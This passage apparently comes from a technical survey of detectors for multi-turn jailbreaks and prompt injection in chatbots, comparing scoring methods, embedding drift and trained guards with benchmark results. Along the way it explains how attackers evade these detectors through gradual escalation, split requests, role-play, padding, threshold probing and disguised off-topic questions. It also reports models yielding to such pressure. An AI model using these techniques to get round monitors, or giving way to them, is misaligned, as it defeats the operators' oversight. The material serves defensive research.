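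*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets the allowance, the amount subtracted from each turn's score, at the average for innocent turns. A small neural network reads the chatbot model's internal activity and gives each turn a risk $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The method converts this risk to log-odds, $\log\frac{r_t}{1-r_t}$, before summing, which makes small increases at low risk count for more. For example, if innocent turns typically have a risk of 0.05, a turn at 0.2 adds about 1.6 to the total, although a risk of 0.2 would not be alarming on its own. Conversations in the main dataset averaged about five turns, too few for much upward drift to show.

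When Yan and colleagues removed CUSUM from their system, it caught more attacks and warned sooner, but also raised far more false alarms:

| | Recall | False positive rate | Average warning before the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| With CUSUM | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 turns |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 turns |

CUSUM's main effect here was to delay an alarm until later turns supported it. The method is meant to find attacks too faint for a single-turn detector, but these turn scores were already informative. A stricter threshold on the version without CUSUM would also have lowered both recall and false positives. Yan and colleagues do not compare the two versions at equal false positive rates, so their results don't show whether CUSUM was worth adding.

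### A sum cannot create evidence

Corll's follow-up paper, *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026), is the best test of accumulation by itself. It covers AI agents, which read files and use tools as well as chat. The attacks spread mild instructions through the text an agent reads. Corll fixed the turn-level detector in advance, so any improvement had to come from the summing. The detector combined a classifier based on short character sequences with a measure of similarity to known attacks. Corll set $k$ to the median innocent score.

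Corll first tested nine attacks whose harmful content was concentrated in a few places, along with 40 innocent sessions. Scoring events one at a time gave an AUROC of 0.766. For whole sessions, using the highest event score gave 0.828 and CUSUM gave 0.858. The difference between the two session results was well within the margin of error, so taking the highest score worked about as well as adding scores up with CUSUM.

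Next, Corll built attacks for which adding up scores should matter. Another model wrote mild instructions to send code to an attacker, and he inserted four of them into each session, all scoring below the single-event alarm of 0.5. He put harmless insertions into other sessions for comparison, then measured how much the insertions raised each session's CUSUM peak. Four attacks and six harmless versions remained after his checks, and the attack had the larger increase in 17 of the 24 pairs, an AUROC of 0.708. The increase in the highest single score didn't separate the two groups (AUROC 0.417), which suggests that accumulation was responsible for the difference. But two of the harmless versions raised the CUSUM peak more than three of the four attacks did, and the four attacks came from only three tasks. Corll presents the result as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as a usable detector.

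The method failed when he broadened the attacks to other actions, such as downloading files. The detector scored almost every event at about 0.42, harmful or not, and the three remaining attacks added nothing to the total. No value of $k$ between 0.25 and 0.5 made the attacks accumulate more than the harmless insertions. At $k = 0.25$, the attack sessions as a whole appeared to stand out, with an AUROC of 0.889, but mostly because they were longer and had higher scores even before the insertions.

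These settings make an attack hard to detect from the sum. With $k$ near 0.43 and a single-event alarm at 0.5, an event that avoids the alarm can add at most 0.07 to the sum, and one quiet event at 0.35 subtracts 0.08. A sum helps only if the turn-level detector gives attacks slightly higher scores than innocent messages. The phrase patterns gave every message in SafeMTData a zero, so adding CUSUM would change nothing. Yan and colleagues used richer turn scores and reached an AUROC of 0.915 on conversations from the same collection.

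### Scores based on probabilities

Hand-set weights leave open how much a match should count. A sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, answers this with probabilities. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) uses it to estimate how many queries an attacker needs in order to learn a hidden fact, but a defender can use the same test to decide whether a session is an attack. For each turn's evidence $z_i$, the detector compares how probable it is under the two explanations and adds the logarithms:

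$$L_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \frac{P(z_i \mid \text{attack})}{P(z_i \mid \text{innocent})}.$$

The detector classifies the session as an attack when $L_n$ reaches $A = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$ and as benign when $L_n$ falls to $-A$. The false-alarm and missed-attack rates then both stay at about $\varepsilon$ or below.

Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of attack turns and 2% of innocent turns. A match adds $\log 10 = 2.30$ to the score, and a turn without one subtracts 0.20. For error rates of 1%, the alarm threshold $A$ is 4.60. The visitor with matches at turns 3, 6, 8 and 10 triggers the alarm at turn 8, with a score of 5.89. A visitor with one match every five turns, whom the CUSUM example missed, triggers it at the fourth match, because that is the match rate assumed for attacks.

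The lower limit is a poor fit for a chatbot because the test would classify the session as harmless and stop after 23 harmless turns, and an attacker could begin at turn 24. CUSUM in effect restarts Wald's test whenever the total would fall below zero, so it never classifies a session as harmless. Yan and colleagues point out that CUSUM also minimizes the delay before an alarm for a given rate of false alarms. That guarantee applies to sums of log probability ratios from independent observations with known probabilities, but not to sums of arbitrary phrase weights.

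Bayesian updating uses the same ratios but also accounts for how common attacks are. The odds that a session is an attack equal the starting odds multiplied by $e^{L_n}$. If 20 of the lead bot's 1,000 monthly sessions are attacks, the starting odds are 1 to 49. By turn 8 the visitor's evidence multiplies them by about 360, which gives a probability of 88%. If only two sessions in 1,000 were attacks, the same evidence would give 42%. An operator can use these probabilities to choose a response, perhaps a warning at 42% and a block at 95%.

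Both methods depend on accurate probability estimates, and multiplying the ratios assumes that turns are independent. Somebody writing a story with a chatbot may use the same role-play phrase in every message. After four matches the calculation multiplies the odds by 10,000, even though the last three add little evidence to the first. The detector would then be very confident that an innocent user was attempting an injection. One remedy is to give less weight to later matches of the same kind. Corll's diversity factor does this crudely by raising the score for new categories.

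### Letting old evidence fade

Many detectors give old turns less weight. In an undated post about his own product, a proxy called Senthex, Yohann, in *How I Detect Multi-Turn Prompt Injections Without ML*, describes a score that keeps 90% of its value at each turn and then adds the new turn's score:

$$S_t = 0.9\,S_{t-1} + s_t.$$

The proxy blocks when $S_t$ exceeds 0.7. A suspicious message from ten turns ago still keeps about a third of its score, since $0.9^{10}$ is 0.35, although Yohann writes that it barely registers. In the running example, the visitor's total reaches 0.86 at the second match, and the proxy blocks at turn 6. Matches that score 0.5 and come every five turns also trigger a block at the second match. If they come every twelve turns, the total never exceeds 0.7. A steady score of 0.07 per turn never exceeds it either, because a constant score of $s$ per turn adds up to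 at most $10s$.

Letting the score fade mainly helps innocent people in long conversations. An accidental match that adds 0.5 at turn 3 fades to 0.03 by turn 30. If the sum never faded, anyone who talked for long enough would cross the threshold.

The drawback is that a message's score fades even though the model still receives the whole message. An instruction planted at turn 2 with a score of 0.4, for example, contributes only 0.14 at turn 12. The peak in Corll's formula never declines, so it suits planted instructions better. A detector could combine the two by letting ordinary suspicion fade but marking any message that sets a rule for later replies, and keeping that mark until the operator removes the message from the history.

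Yohann's proxy has one permanent check of this kind, which searches the chatbot's earlier replies for signs that a jailbreak has worked and adds 0.2 if it finds one. Using the replies is sensible, but the list of signs includes "sure, i can help with that", which a polite support bot might write in response to a harmless request.

Yohann's proxy stores each session's score for only an hour, so a user who pauses for longer starts again from zero. If the operator's software doesn't supply a session identifier, the proxy derives one from the system prompt and the first two user messages. Two visitors who open with "hi" and "how much does it cost?" would then share a score, and one could be blocked for what the other wrote.

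Some proxies also look at the order of the scores. The documentation page *Injection Scoring & Trajectory Detection* describes an open-source proxy that raises an alert when scores climb from 0.2 to 0.35, then 0.5, then 0.6, even if each is below the threshold. Yohann's proxy checks whether the last three scores rise. Such rules can catch escalation early, but an attacker can avoid them by alternating bold and mild messages. They can also raise false alarms, because three different scores in random order rise one time in six.

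A sum also misses an instruction that a user has split into harmless-looking pieces. Yohann's proxy therefore joins the last three user messages and scores them as one. It flags them if the combined score exceeds 0.5 and no single message scored above 0.2. A user could get past this by putting a few ordinary messages between the pieces.

To make probing harder, the open-source proxy hides the exact score from the user, and Yohann's proxy randomly varies its threshold by up to 15% in either direction. However, somebody who resends a borderline message may then get a more lenient threshold. Yohann counters this by lowering the threshold to 0.5 after three suspicious requests and to 0.3 when the user keeps rewording them. After five blocks, his proxy refuses everything for 15 minutes. He lists the kinds of attack it stopped but gives no false positive rate. Like Maiorano's cooldown, Yohann's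 rules could also stop an innocent customer who rewords a blocked question.

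## How is topic drift measured, and what does it reveal?

A drift score compares the meanings of messages, so it can detect a change of subject even if every message is polite. Searching for phrase patterns, by contrast, misses gradual attacks that contain no suspicious wording.

### Turning sentences into distances

An embedding model converts a piece of text into an embedding, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train these models to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. "What does an alarm cost?" and "How much do you charge for a security system?" share hardly any words, but their embeddings should be close.

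Each list works like an arrow pointing in some direction, and cosine similarity measures the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.04. The drift score at turn $t$ is the cosine distance

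$$D_t = 1 - \cos(e_0, e_t),$$

where $e_0$ is the embedding of a reference text and $e_t$ is the embedding of the conversation's current state. Mishra and colleagues use the user's declared intent as the reference and a summary of the conversation as the current state. Other detectors embed only the latest message. The typical distance between unrelated texts varies from one embedding model to another, so an operator who changes models has to set the threshold again.

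### Choosing a reference point

The simplest reference point for measuring drift is the opening message, which requires no preparation by the operator. But many people open with a greeting, and almost any real question is far from "hi". People also change the subject. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) sorted user messages from WildChat and found that 27% were opening requests and 40% were new requests later in a conversation, so new requests made up about 55% of messages after the first. Some stayed close to the earlier theme, but others were unrelated. *WildChat* (2024), which introduced the collection, gives the example of a user who asked whether it was wrong to feel depressed and then asked for PHP code.

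The drift score also depends on whose messages the detector embeds. In every condition of the voice conversations in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), users moved further from the opening context than the model did. A score based on user messages would therefore run higher than one based on the model's replies, even when nobody was attacking.

Measuring from the previous turn avoids using an uninformative greeting as the baseline, and it counts a single change of subject only once. But it detects gradual escalation poorly, because small angles produce very small cosine distances. If each message points 15 degrees away from the one before, always turning in the same direction, each step has a distance of 1 − cos 15°, or 0.034. After six steps the conversation is at a right angle to its opening, a distance of 1. Adding up the steps doesn't fix this, since they total only 0.20, while a single innocent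 jump to an unrelated subject can count as 1. Real messages also differ in wording and detail, so the sum grows with every turn and partly measures how long the conversation is.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) used both measures to study 36,951 turns in which users pressed nine models to abandon correct answers. Sudden jumps between prompts were associated with a sharply higher risk of a wrong answer, but a large cumulative drift was associated with a lower risk. The study measured consistency under pressure, not misuse, but its results are a reason not to treat all drift as dangerous.

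An operator whose bot has a narrow purpose can instead measure drift from the permitted subject. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) defines a message as off-topic if it is irrelevant to the scope set in the system prompt. One of its detectors embeds the system prompt and the message separately, and another processes them together. The assistant in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026) compares each question with the passages it retrieves from its own documents and rejects the question if the average similarity is below 0.3. It then compares its answer with the same passages and requires a similarity of at least 0.5.

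Measuring drift from the chatbot's permitted subject is harder to manipulate than measuring it from the opening message, because an attacker chooses the opening message but not the permitted subject. However, the permitted subject is of little use as a baseline for a general-purpose chatbot, where almost every subject is permitted.

The reference point can also move with the conversation. *HoloAegis* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps two running averages of the embeddings, one that adapts quickly to new turns and one that adapts slowly, and uses the distance between them as the drift score. When the subject changes, the quick average moves first and the score rises. If the visitor stays on the new subject, the slow average catches up and the score falls again. In a test on 496 conversations, a classifier using this difference had an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.656 for one using only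 the last turn. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the improvement could be due to chance.

### Two conversations that drift equally far

The lead bot for a home-security firm shows how these references can mislead. In the following invented example, an innocent visitor changes the subject:

| Turn | Innocent visitor | From opening | From previous turn | From permitted subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
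| 1 | Asks which alarms the firm installs | 0 | – | 0.20 |
| 2 | Asks about monthly prices | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Asks how soon the firm could install one | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 4 | Asks for help with a birthday invitation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 5 | Asks for a shorter version | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

An attacker opens with the same question and escalates gradually:

| Turn | Attacker | From opening | From previous turn | From permitted subject |
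|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks which alarms the firm installs | 0 | – | 0.20 |
| 2 | Asks which weak points they protect | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 3 | Asks how burglars exploit those points | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 4 | Asks for more detail about one method | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | Makes a request the bot would have refused at turn 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both conversations end at a distance of 0.70 from the opening. An alarm set at 0.6 would flag the innocent visitor at turn 4 and the attacker at turn 5, by which time the harmful request has arrived. If the detector measured distance from the previous turn or from the permitted subject, the same alarm would flag only the innocent visitor, because the attacker moves in small steps and keeps talking about home security.

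Distance doesn't show direction, so a detector also needs a way to tell whether the conversation is approaching something harmful. *HoloAegis* attempts this for single messages by comparing each one with known safe and unsafe texts. Its AUROC was 0.96 for recognizing toxic messages in the ToxicChat dataset, but only 0.62 on XSTest, which includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A worried homeowner's question about burglars could be hard to classify for the same reason.

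### Adding drift to other signals

Drift is usually combined with other signals. *Temporal Context Awareness* (Kulkarni and Namer, 2025) proposes combining it with checks on whether the user's intentions stay consistent, but reports only preliminary results from simulated attacks. Mishra and colleagues tested a combination more thoroughly. They add two other signals because they treat drift as weak evidence that should not trigger a response on its own.

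One tracks how much the chatbot has disclosed about each person, organization or place. For a person, the list of possible facts includes employer, location and schedule. The detector adds up the weights of the facts disclosed so far, with more weight for sensitive ones, and multiplies the total by the square of the share disclosed. If all facts have the same weight, half a profile counts only an eighth as much as a complete one. The other signal rises when the chatbot's refusals become less frequent over a window of six turns. With the default weights, the running risk score is

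$$R_t = 0.35\,\frac{D_t}{2} + 0.45\,A_t + 0.20\,C_t,$$

where $A_t$ stands for accumulated disclosures and $C_t$ for softening refusals, both between 0 and 1. The suggested warning level for this combined score is 0.45.

At turn 5 of the example, drift adds 0.12 to each visitor's score. Answers about burglary methods disclose nothing about a particular person or organization, so $A_t$ would stay near zero. Even if $C_t$ reached its maximum, the attacker's total would be only 0.32. With these weights, the combined score could not reach the warning level for this attack without evidence of disclosures. But Mishra and colleagues list a separate warning level for the refusal signal, so softening refusals could still lead to a warning.

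The first benchmark contained 1,200 artificial sessions of eight user messages each. Half were attacks and half were innocent sessions on matching topics. The attacks split up a harmful task, wore down the chatbot's refusals or collected facts about a person. The default weights gave an AUROC of 0.598 on the 240 test sessions. At a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks, the detector flagged 67% of innocent sessions. A larger benchmark of 2,000 sessions varied the wording and added attacks that used role-play or padding. The AUROC fell to 0.523, hardly better than guessing.

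Mishra and colleagues then searched for better weights on the larger benchmark. The best mix reached 0.784 on the test sessions, with weights of 0 for drift, 0.05 for disclosures and 0.95 for softening refusals. They also write that the search gave every signal a weight of at least 0.05, which contradicts the zero for drift. The reported weights add up to 1, so they are probably right and the description of the search wrong. Either way, the best mix made almost no use of drift. Fixed weights were part of the problem, since CRA-Net, a learned model from the same study, did much better with these signals and a few others.

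Drift alone had an AUROC of 0.553 on the first benchmark and 0.616 on a reworded version with the same three kinds of attack. These averages conceal large differences, as the results by kind of attack on the larger benchmark show:

| Kind of attack | Drift alone | Default mix |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting up a harmful task | 0.999 | 0.941 |
| Wearing down refusals | 0.963 | 0.997 |
| Collecting facts about a person | 0.204 | 0.417 |
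| Role-play | 0.653 | 0.268 |
| Padding | 0.792 | 0.255 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that innocent sessions tended to score higher than attacks. On the first benchmark, Mishra and colleagues' default mix scored 0.159 on attacks that collected facts about a person, and their results suggest that drift was the cause. Removing drift raised the score to 0.678, while removing disclosures lowered it to 0.000. This is probably because the matching innocent sessions discussed historical figures such as Marie Curie, and questions about a famous scientist's life and work cover more ground than questions about one private person's details. Mishra and colleagues instead blame the disclosure signal, because the innocent sessions mentioned many names.

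Drift was also weak against attacks written by people. Mishra and colleagues compared 750 of these attacks with 222 innocent chats, all with three user messages. Drift alone had an AUROC of 0.616, and catching 90% of the attacks would have meant flagging 64% of the innocent chats. In a similar test with the same attacks and 132 innocent chats, the default mix had an AUROC of 0.083, meaning it nearly always rated innocent chats as riskier than attacks. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to drift, which rises when people discuss several topics. But drift alone was slightly better than chance at ranking these attacks above innocent chats in the other test, so the disclosure or refusal signal probably contributed more to the low score.

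### How role-play and padding keep drift low

Mishra and colleagues designed the role-play and padding attacks to get past a drift score. In the role-play attacks, the user gives the chatbot a character and then makes the harmful request within the story. The setting, names and style make up much of the text and stay the same from message to message, so the embedding may change little when the request becomes harmful. If the opening message introduces the story, the reference already contains the story too.

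If drift were measured from the chatbot's permitted subject, a home-security bot could register a fantasy story as off-topic at the first turn. But the score might not rise further when the story turned harmful, and the story would not be off-topic for a creative-writing chatbot.

Padding works by surrounding the harmful message with long, harmless ones. Suppose a detector averages the embeddings of all messages, and ten harmless messages point in the same direction as the reference while one harmful message is at a right angle to it. If all the embeddings have the same length, the similarity between the average and the reference is

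$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{10^2 + 1^2}} = 0.995,$$

which gives a drift score of only 0.005. A summary of the conversation can have the same weakness if the harmful request takes up one line in a long text. Scoring each message separately would give the harmful one a distance of 1, but it would do the same for the birthday invitation.

Padding that covers many subjects hides the attack differently, by raising the drift score before the harmful message arrives so that the message no longer stands out. Neither padding nor role-play fully hid the attacks in the tests. Drift still ranked most attacks above innocent sessions that had the same kind of role-play or padding but no harmful request.

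### The shape of a conversation

A drift score compares two points without measuring the path between them. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) examined whether the path contains more information. They treated the embeddings of successive messages as points on a path and measured its total length, the distance between its ends and its typical step size. They also recorded patterns over time, such as how long one number in the embeddings kept falling.

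The data came from 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks on four models, with a limit of eight turns. Simple classifiers distinguished successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991. Nearly all of this accuracy came from conversation length, since every failed attack used all eight turns, while successful attacks ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count from the data barely changed the result, because the path gets longer with every message and so its length carries the same information.

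Ozmen and Majumdar therefore compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted at least that long. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They estimated the contribution of length with a formula that assumes normally distributed features:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the two groups in standard deviations, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a gap of 3.35, and 0.70 to a gap of 0.74. If length and shape are independent, their squared gaps add, so length accounts for $1-(0.74/3.35)^2$, or 95%, of the total squared gap.

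The control also removed most of the successful attacks. Of the 2,926 conversations left, 22% were successful attacks, or about 640 of the original 5,240 or so. The remaining signal therefore applies only to attacks that took at least six turns to succeed. Some succeeded at exactly turn six, so the classifier's input included the harmful answer itself. With only the first two turns as input, the AUROC was 0.61, still better than guessing.

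With embeddings built from word counts, the most consistent patterns were long runs of falling values and unusually low values clustered at particular points in the conversation. Ozmen and Majumdar interpret the falling runs as the model gradually giving in. With embeddings from a language model, path length was the most consistent feature, even though every conversation now had the same number of turns. Word counts did at least as well as the language-model embeddings, with a best AUROC of 0.70 against 0.67, so the signal may depend little on a deep analysis of meaning.

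The experiment included only Crescendo attacks, so the AUROC of 0.70 measures how well the classifier predicts whether an attack will succeed, not how well it distinguishes attackers from customers.

### Drift as a breach of the bot's purpose

The visitor with the birthday invitation isn't attacking the home-security bot, but the operator may not want to pay for the answer. Here the operator wants to know whether the conversation has left the permitted subject, and distance from that subject is direct evidence. A polite redirect is usually enough. The design in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) measures how far each reply is from a sample reply that suits the bot's role. It is similarly cautious about large deviations, which it escalates instead of blocking because legitimate replies vary too.

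The word "drift" can also refer to a failure by the model. *Towards Trajectory-Level Alignment* proposes an Intent Drift Score for conversations in which the model gradually loses track of what the user wants. The score correlates above 0.82 with human ratings, but a high value would suggest that the assistant is performing poorly rather than that the user is hostile.

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested how well models keep to a bot's purpose without a separate detector. They wrote system prompts for 21 bots with jobs such as booking medical appointments, and gave each bot 50 questions within its purpose and 3,351 factual exam questions outside it. They also had a language model disguise the exam questions as relevant ones. In one example, the medical booking bot refused to convert a mixed number into a fraction, but converted it when the user presented the number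 as a transaction in a compliance audit.

These are some of the English results, all for models from 2025 or earlier:

| Model | Accepted relevant questions | Refused plain off-topic questions | Refused disguised questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
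| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

A drift score would be most useful for a bot built on a model like Llama-3.3, which answered many plainly irrelevant questions. It would help less with disguised ones. When Lei and colleagues plotted embeddings for the medical booking bot, the disguised math questions were closer to the relevant questions than the undisguised ones were, so they would also be closer to the permitted subject.

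A harmless breach can also make later ones easier. In a further experiment with a human-resources bot, Lei and colleagues gave each of five models a disguised question that it had previously answered, then asked another off-topic question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain questions and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. After the breach, all five models' refusal rates for disguised questions fell by 25 to 66 percentage points. Ignoring harmless off-topic use may therefore make a bot easier to pull off topic later in the session.

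Reminding the model of its purpose often helped. Lei and colleagues added an instruction after each user message telling the model to focus on the system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of relevant ones. But with the same reminder, Gemma-3 (27B) accepted only 37.1% of relevant questions, down from 73.7%. An operator would therefore need to test the reminder on ordinary customer questions before using it.

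## Do models that read the whole conversation detect more?

Phrase weights and hand-weighted drift scores reduce each message to a few numbers and combine them with a fixed formula. A trained model can instead learn from labeled conversations which information to keep and how to combine it. Developers have built small models that update a memory at every turn, larger ones that compare all the messages, and language models that write a judgment before the chatbot replies.

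Many of their tests report F1, which combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged conversations that really are attacks:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

F1 is 1 only if a detector catches every attack and flags nothing else. The score also depends on how common attacks are. The invented detector for the lead bot caught 16 of 20 attacks, but only 16 of its 65 flags were correct, so its F1 is 0.38. If half of the sessions were attacks, the same recall and false positive rate would give an F1 of 0.86. Test sets usually contain a much larger share of attacks than ordinary traffic does, so an operator should expect a lower F1 than the published figure.

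### A memory updated at every turn

*DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the company Highflame. An encoder turns the newest user message into a list of 1,024 numbers, giving more weight to words that suggest an attack. A recurrent network then uses this list to update its hidden state, a memory of 2,048 numbers that it carries from turn to turn. A classifier uses both the updated memory and the new message to estimate the probability that the conversation is an attack. Including the new message directly keeps the memory of earlier turns from hiding a single blatant request.

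At each turn, the network proposes a new value for every number in the memory and moves the old value part of the way toward it:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m_{\text{old}} + z\,(m_{\text{proposed}} - m_{\text{old}}).$$

The network calculates a separate $z$ between 0 and 1 for each number it stores, and a low $z$ keeps most of the old value. Yohann's score always keeps 90% of its old value, which is equivalent to a fixed $z$ of 0.1. A trained network could keep evidence of a planted instruction for many turns while letting ordinary chat fade, but Albrethsen and colleagues do not test whether theirs does.

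They trained it on 437,058 conversations, about a fifth of them malicious. The test set had 210 attacks and 800 innocent conversations:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepContext | 83% | 86% | 0.84 | 19 ms |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 60% | 76% | 0.67 | 4 ms |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 (8B) | 57% | 83% | 0.67 | 125 ms |
| GPT-5 nano | 55% | 81% | 0.65 | 317 ms |
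| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 42% | 65% | 0.51 | 43 ms |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 36% | 84% | 0.51 | 64 ms |

DeepContext's 19 ms running time should not increase as the conversation gets longer, because it never rereads old messages. Without a graphics processor, it takes 474 ms. The time for GPT-5 nano includes network delay.

DeepContext's recall and precision imply a false positive rate of about 3.5%. For the lead bot, where 20 of 1,000 sessions are attacks, the same error rates would give a precision of 32% and an F1 of 0.46.

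It isn't clear how much of DeepContext's lead comes from its memory, because Albrethsen and colleagues did not test a version without it. DeepContext also came first on JailbreakBench, a set of single prompts where memory can't help, with an F1 of 0.98 against 0.88 for Qwen3Guard. Its encoder and training data therefore give it an advantage even without conversation history. Some of the test conversations came from the same collections as the training data, though not the same samples. The attacks were also longer than the innocent conversations, with a median of seven turns against four, and a recurrent network can use that difference to tell them apart.

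### CRA-Net and its transfer to human-written attacks

CRA-Net, from Mishra and colleagues, is also a recurrent network but far smaller, with about 52,000 parameters. At each turn it receives eight numbers rather than the text: the drift, disclosure and softening-refusal signals; the length of the reply; the turn number; the count of newly mentioned people, organizations and places; the probability that the reply is a refusal; and a risk score from any message filter the operator already has. It outputs a probability that the session is unsafe.

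Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net on 720 artificial sessions. To stop it from using session length as a shortcut, they added a second, small network to predict the turn number from CRA-Net's memory, and they penalized CRA-Net when the prediction was right. CRA-Net had an AUROC of 0.993 on the test sessions. When they retrained and tested it on sessions with more varied wording, its AUROC fell to 0.829, and its false positive rate at a threshold meant to catch 90% of attacks rose from 0.8% to 42.5%. A variant trained to keep the type of attack out of its memory as well had an AUROC of 0.919 on both sets of sessions.

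Next they tried CRA-Net on the 750 attacks, which they describe as human-written, and the 222 innocent chats from their test of drift alone. CRA-Net, trained only on artificial sessions, reached an AUROC of 0.919, and the variant reached 0.929. Two general guard models read the full transcripts without special training. The 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.997, while the one-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. Llama Guard 3 had scored 0.996 on artificial sessions, so a good result on those is weak evidence of performance elsewhere.

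CRA-Net's ranking transferred well to human-written attacks, but at the threshold set on artificial sessions it caught only 20.7% of them, with 1.8% false positives. An operator would have to set the threshold again using real conversations. Lowering it until CRA-Net caught 90% of the human-written attacks would have raised false positives to 16.2%.

Mishra and colleagues recommend choosing the threshold from innocent chats. They report that, with a threshold chosen this way, the variant caught every attack in an artificial test set and had no false positives among 1,000 real chats. But they also report that it caught only 90% of the attacks at a slightly lower threshold. The two figures can't both be right for the same sessions, because raising a threshold can't increase recall.

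Qwen3Guard ranks conversations better than CRA-Net, but Mishra and colleagues suggest that CRA-Net offers speed, a score at every turn, an explanation of which signal rose, and not having to send conversations to another company. The privacy argument doesn't apply to Qwen3Guard, because its weights are public and an operator can run it privately. An operator can also run a guard after every turn. CRA-Net itself needs 0.2 ms for an eight-turn session, but calculating its three main signals takes 73 ms per turn at that length and 1,743 ms at 128 turns. Llama Guard 3 read an eight-turn transcript in 84 ms. Mishra and colleagues put Qwen3Guard at about a second per session on an ordinary processor, but their timing table has no measurement for it.

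The clearest benefit is therefore the explanation, which can show someone reviewing a flagged session that, for example, refusals softened after turn 4. CRA-Net accepts a filter's score as an input, so an operator could also add it to an existing guard rather than replace the guard. Mishra and colleagues do not test whether this combination improves on Qwen3Guard alone, and CRA-Net often fails on kinds of attack that were missing from its training.

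Qwen3Guard's AUROC was nearly perfect here, but a larger version caught only 36% of the attacks in the DeepContext test. One reason for the difference may be that AUROC measures ranking, while recall depends on the threshold. The attacks also differed, so an operator can't assume that a guard's result on one collection will hold for another.

### Encoding each message, then comparing them

A recurrent network has to select what to keep from each message before it processes the later ones. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a design from the security company Zscaler that goes back over the whole conversation. An encoder with 278 million parameters processes each user message and each reply separately, producing a summary of each one and a set of numbers for every token. A second,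 smaller network compares the summaries, which can reveal that a user has returned to a refused request. It can also look up individual words in any message. The model outputs the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak.

Processing messages separately saves computation. Language models normally compare every token with every other, so processing 24 messages of 256 tokens each as one text requires about 37.7 million comparisons per layer. Encoding them separately requires about 1.6 million, and the second network adds relatively little. Hu and colleagues do not report running times.

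The savings also depend on cutting text. The detector reads only the first 256 tokens of each message and only the latest 24 messages, or about 12 turns. By turn 14, it no longer receives an instruction planted at turn 1, even though the chatbot still does. A user could also hide a request from the detector by putting a few hundred words of padding before it. The test conversations averaged nine messages, so most were too short to reach the 24-message limit.

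Hu and colleagues trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, nearly half of them jailbreaks, and tested it on 14,038, of which 5,856 were jailbreaks. They report an F1 of 0.9394, against 0.8691 for Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship Opus model. But the recall and precision they give for Opus, 78.3% and 90.6%, yield an F1 of 0.84, so the detector's lead is 0.10 and not 0.07. The F1 values below follow from the published recall and precision:

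| Detector | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full hierarchical model | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.94 |
| Cannot look up individual words | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.92 |
| Cannot compare message summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.86 |
| Averages the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% | 0.84 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% | 0.77 |

The version that only averages the summaries ignores the order of the messages and how they relate, yet it did about as well as Opus. Training on similar conversations was therefore enough to match a much larger general model. The rest of the lead comes from comparing the messages, which is good evidence for the design because the versions share an encoder.

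The comparison with Opus is less fair. Hu and colleagues generated more than half of the test jailbreaks themselves, using attack types that also occur in the training data. The innocent conversations in the training and test sets came largely from the same public collections. They removed duplicates and near-duplicates, but their detector, unlike Opus, had still learned what these attacks look like and what the benchmark counts as a jailbreak.

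### Specialized guards and general models

An earlier study, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), reached the opposite result. It asked general language models whether a message was harmful and compared them with five specialized products. GPT-4 came first, with an overall score of 0.926 out of 1 and 1.5% false positives. The best specialized product, NVIDIA's NeMo, scored 0.820 with 18.9% false positives, and it relied on a general model, GPT-3.5, with an elaborate prompt. Some of the other products recognized familiar jailbreak wording but missed nearly all harmful questions that users asked directly.

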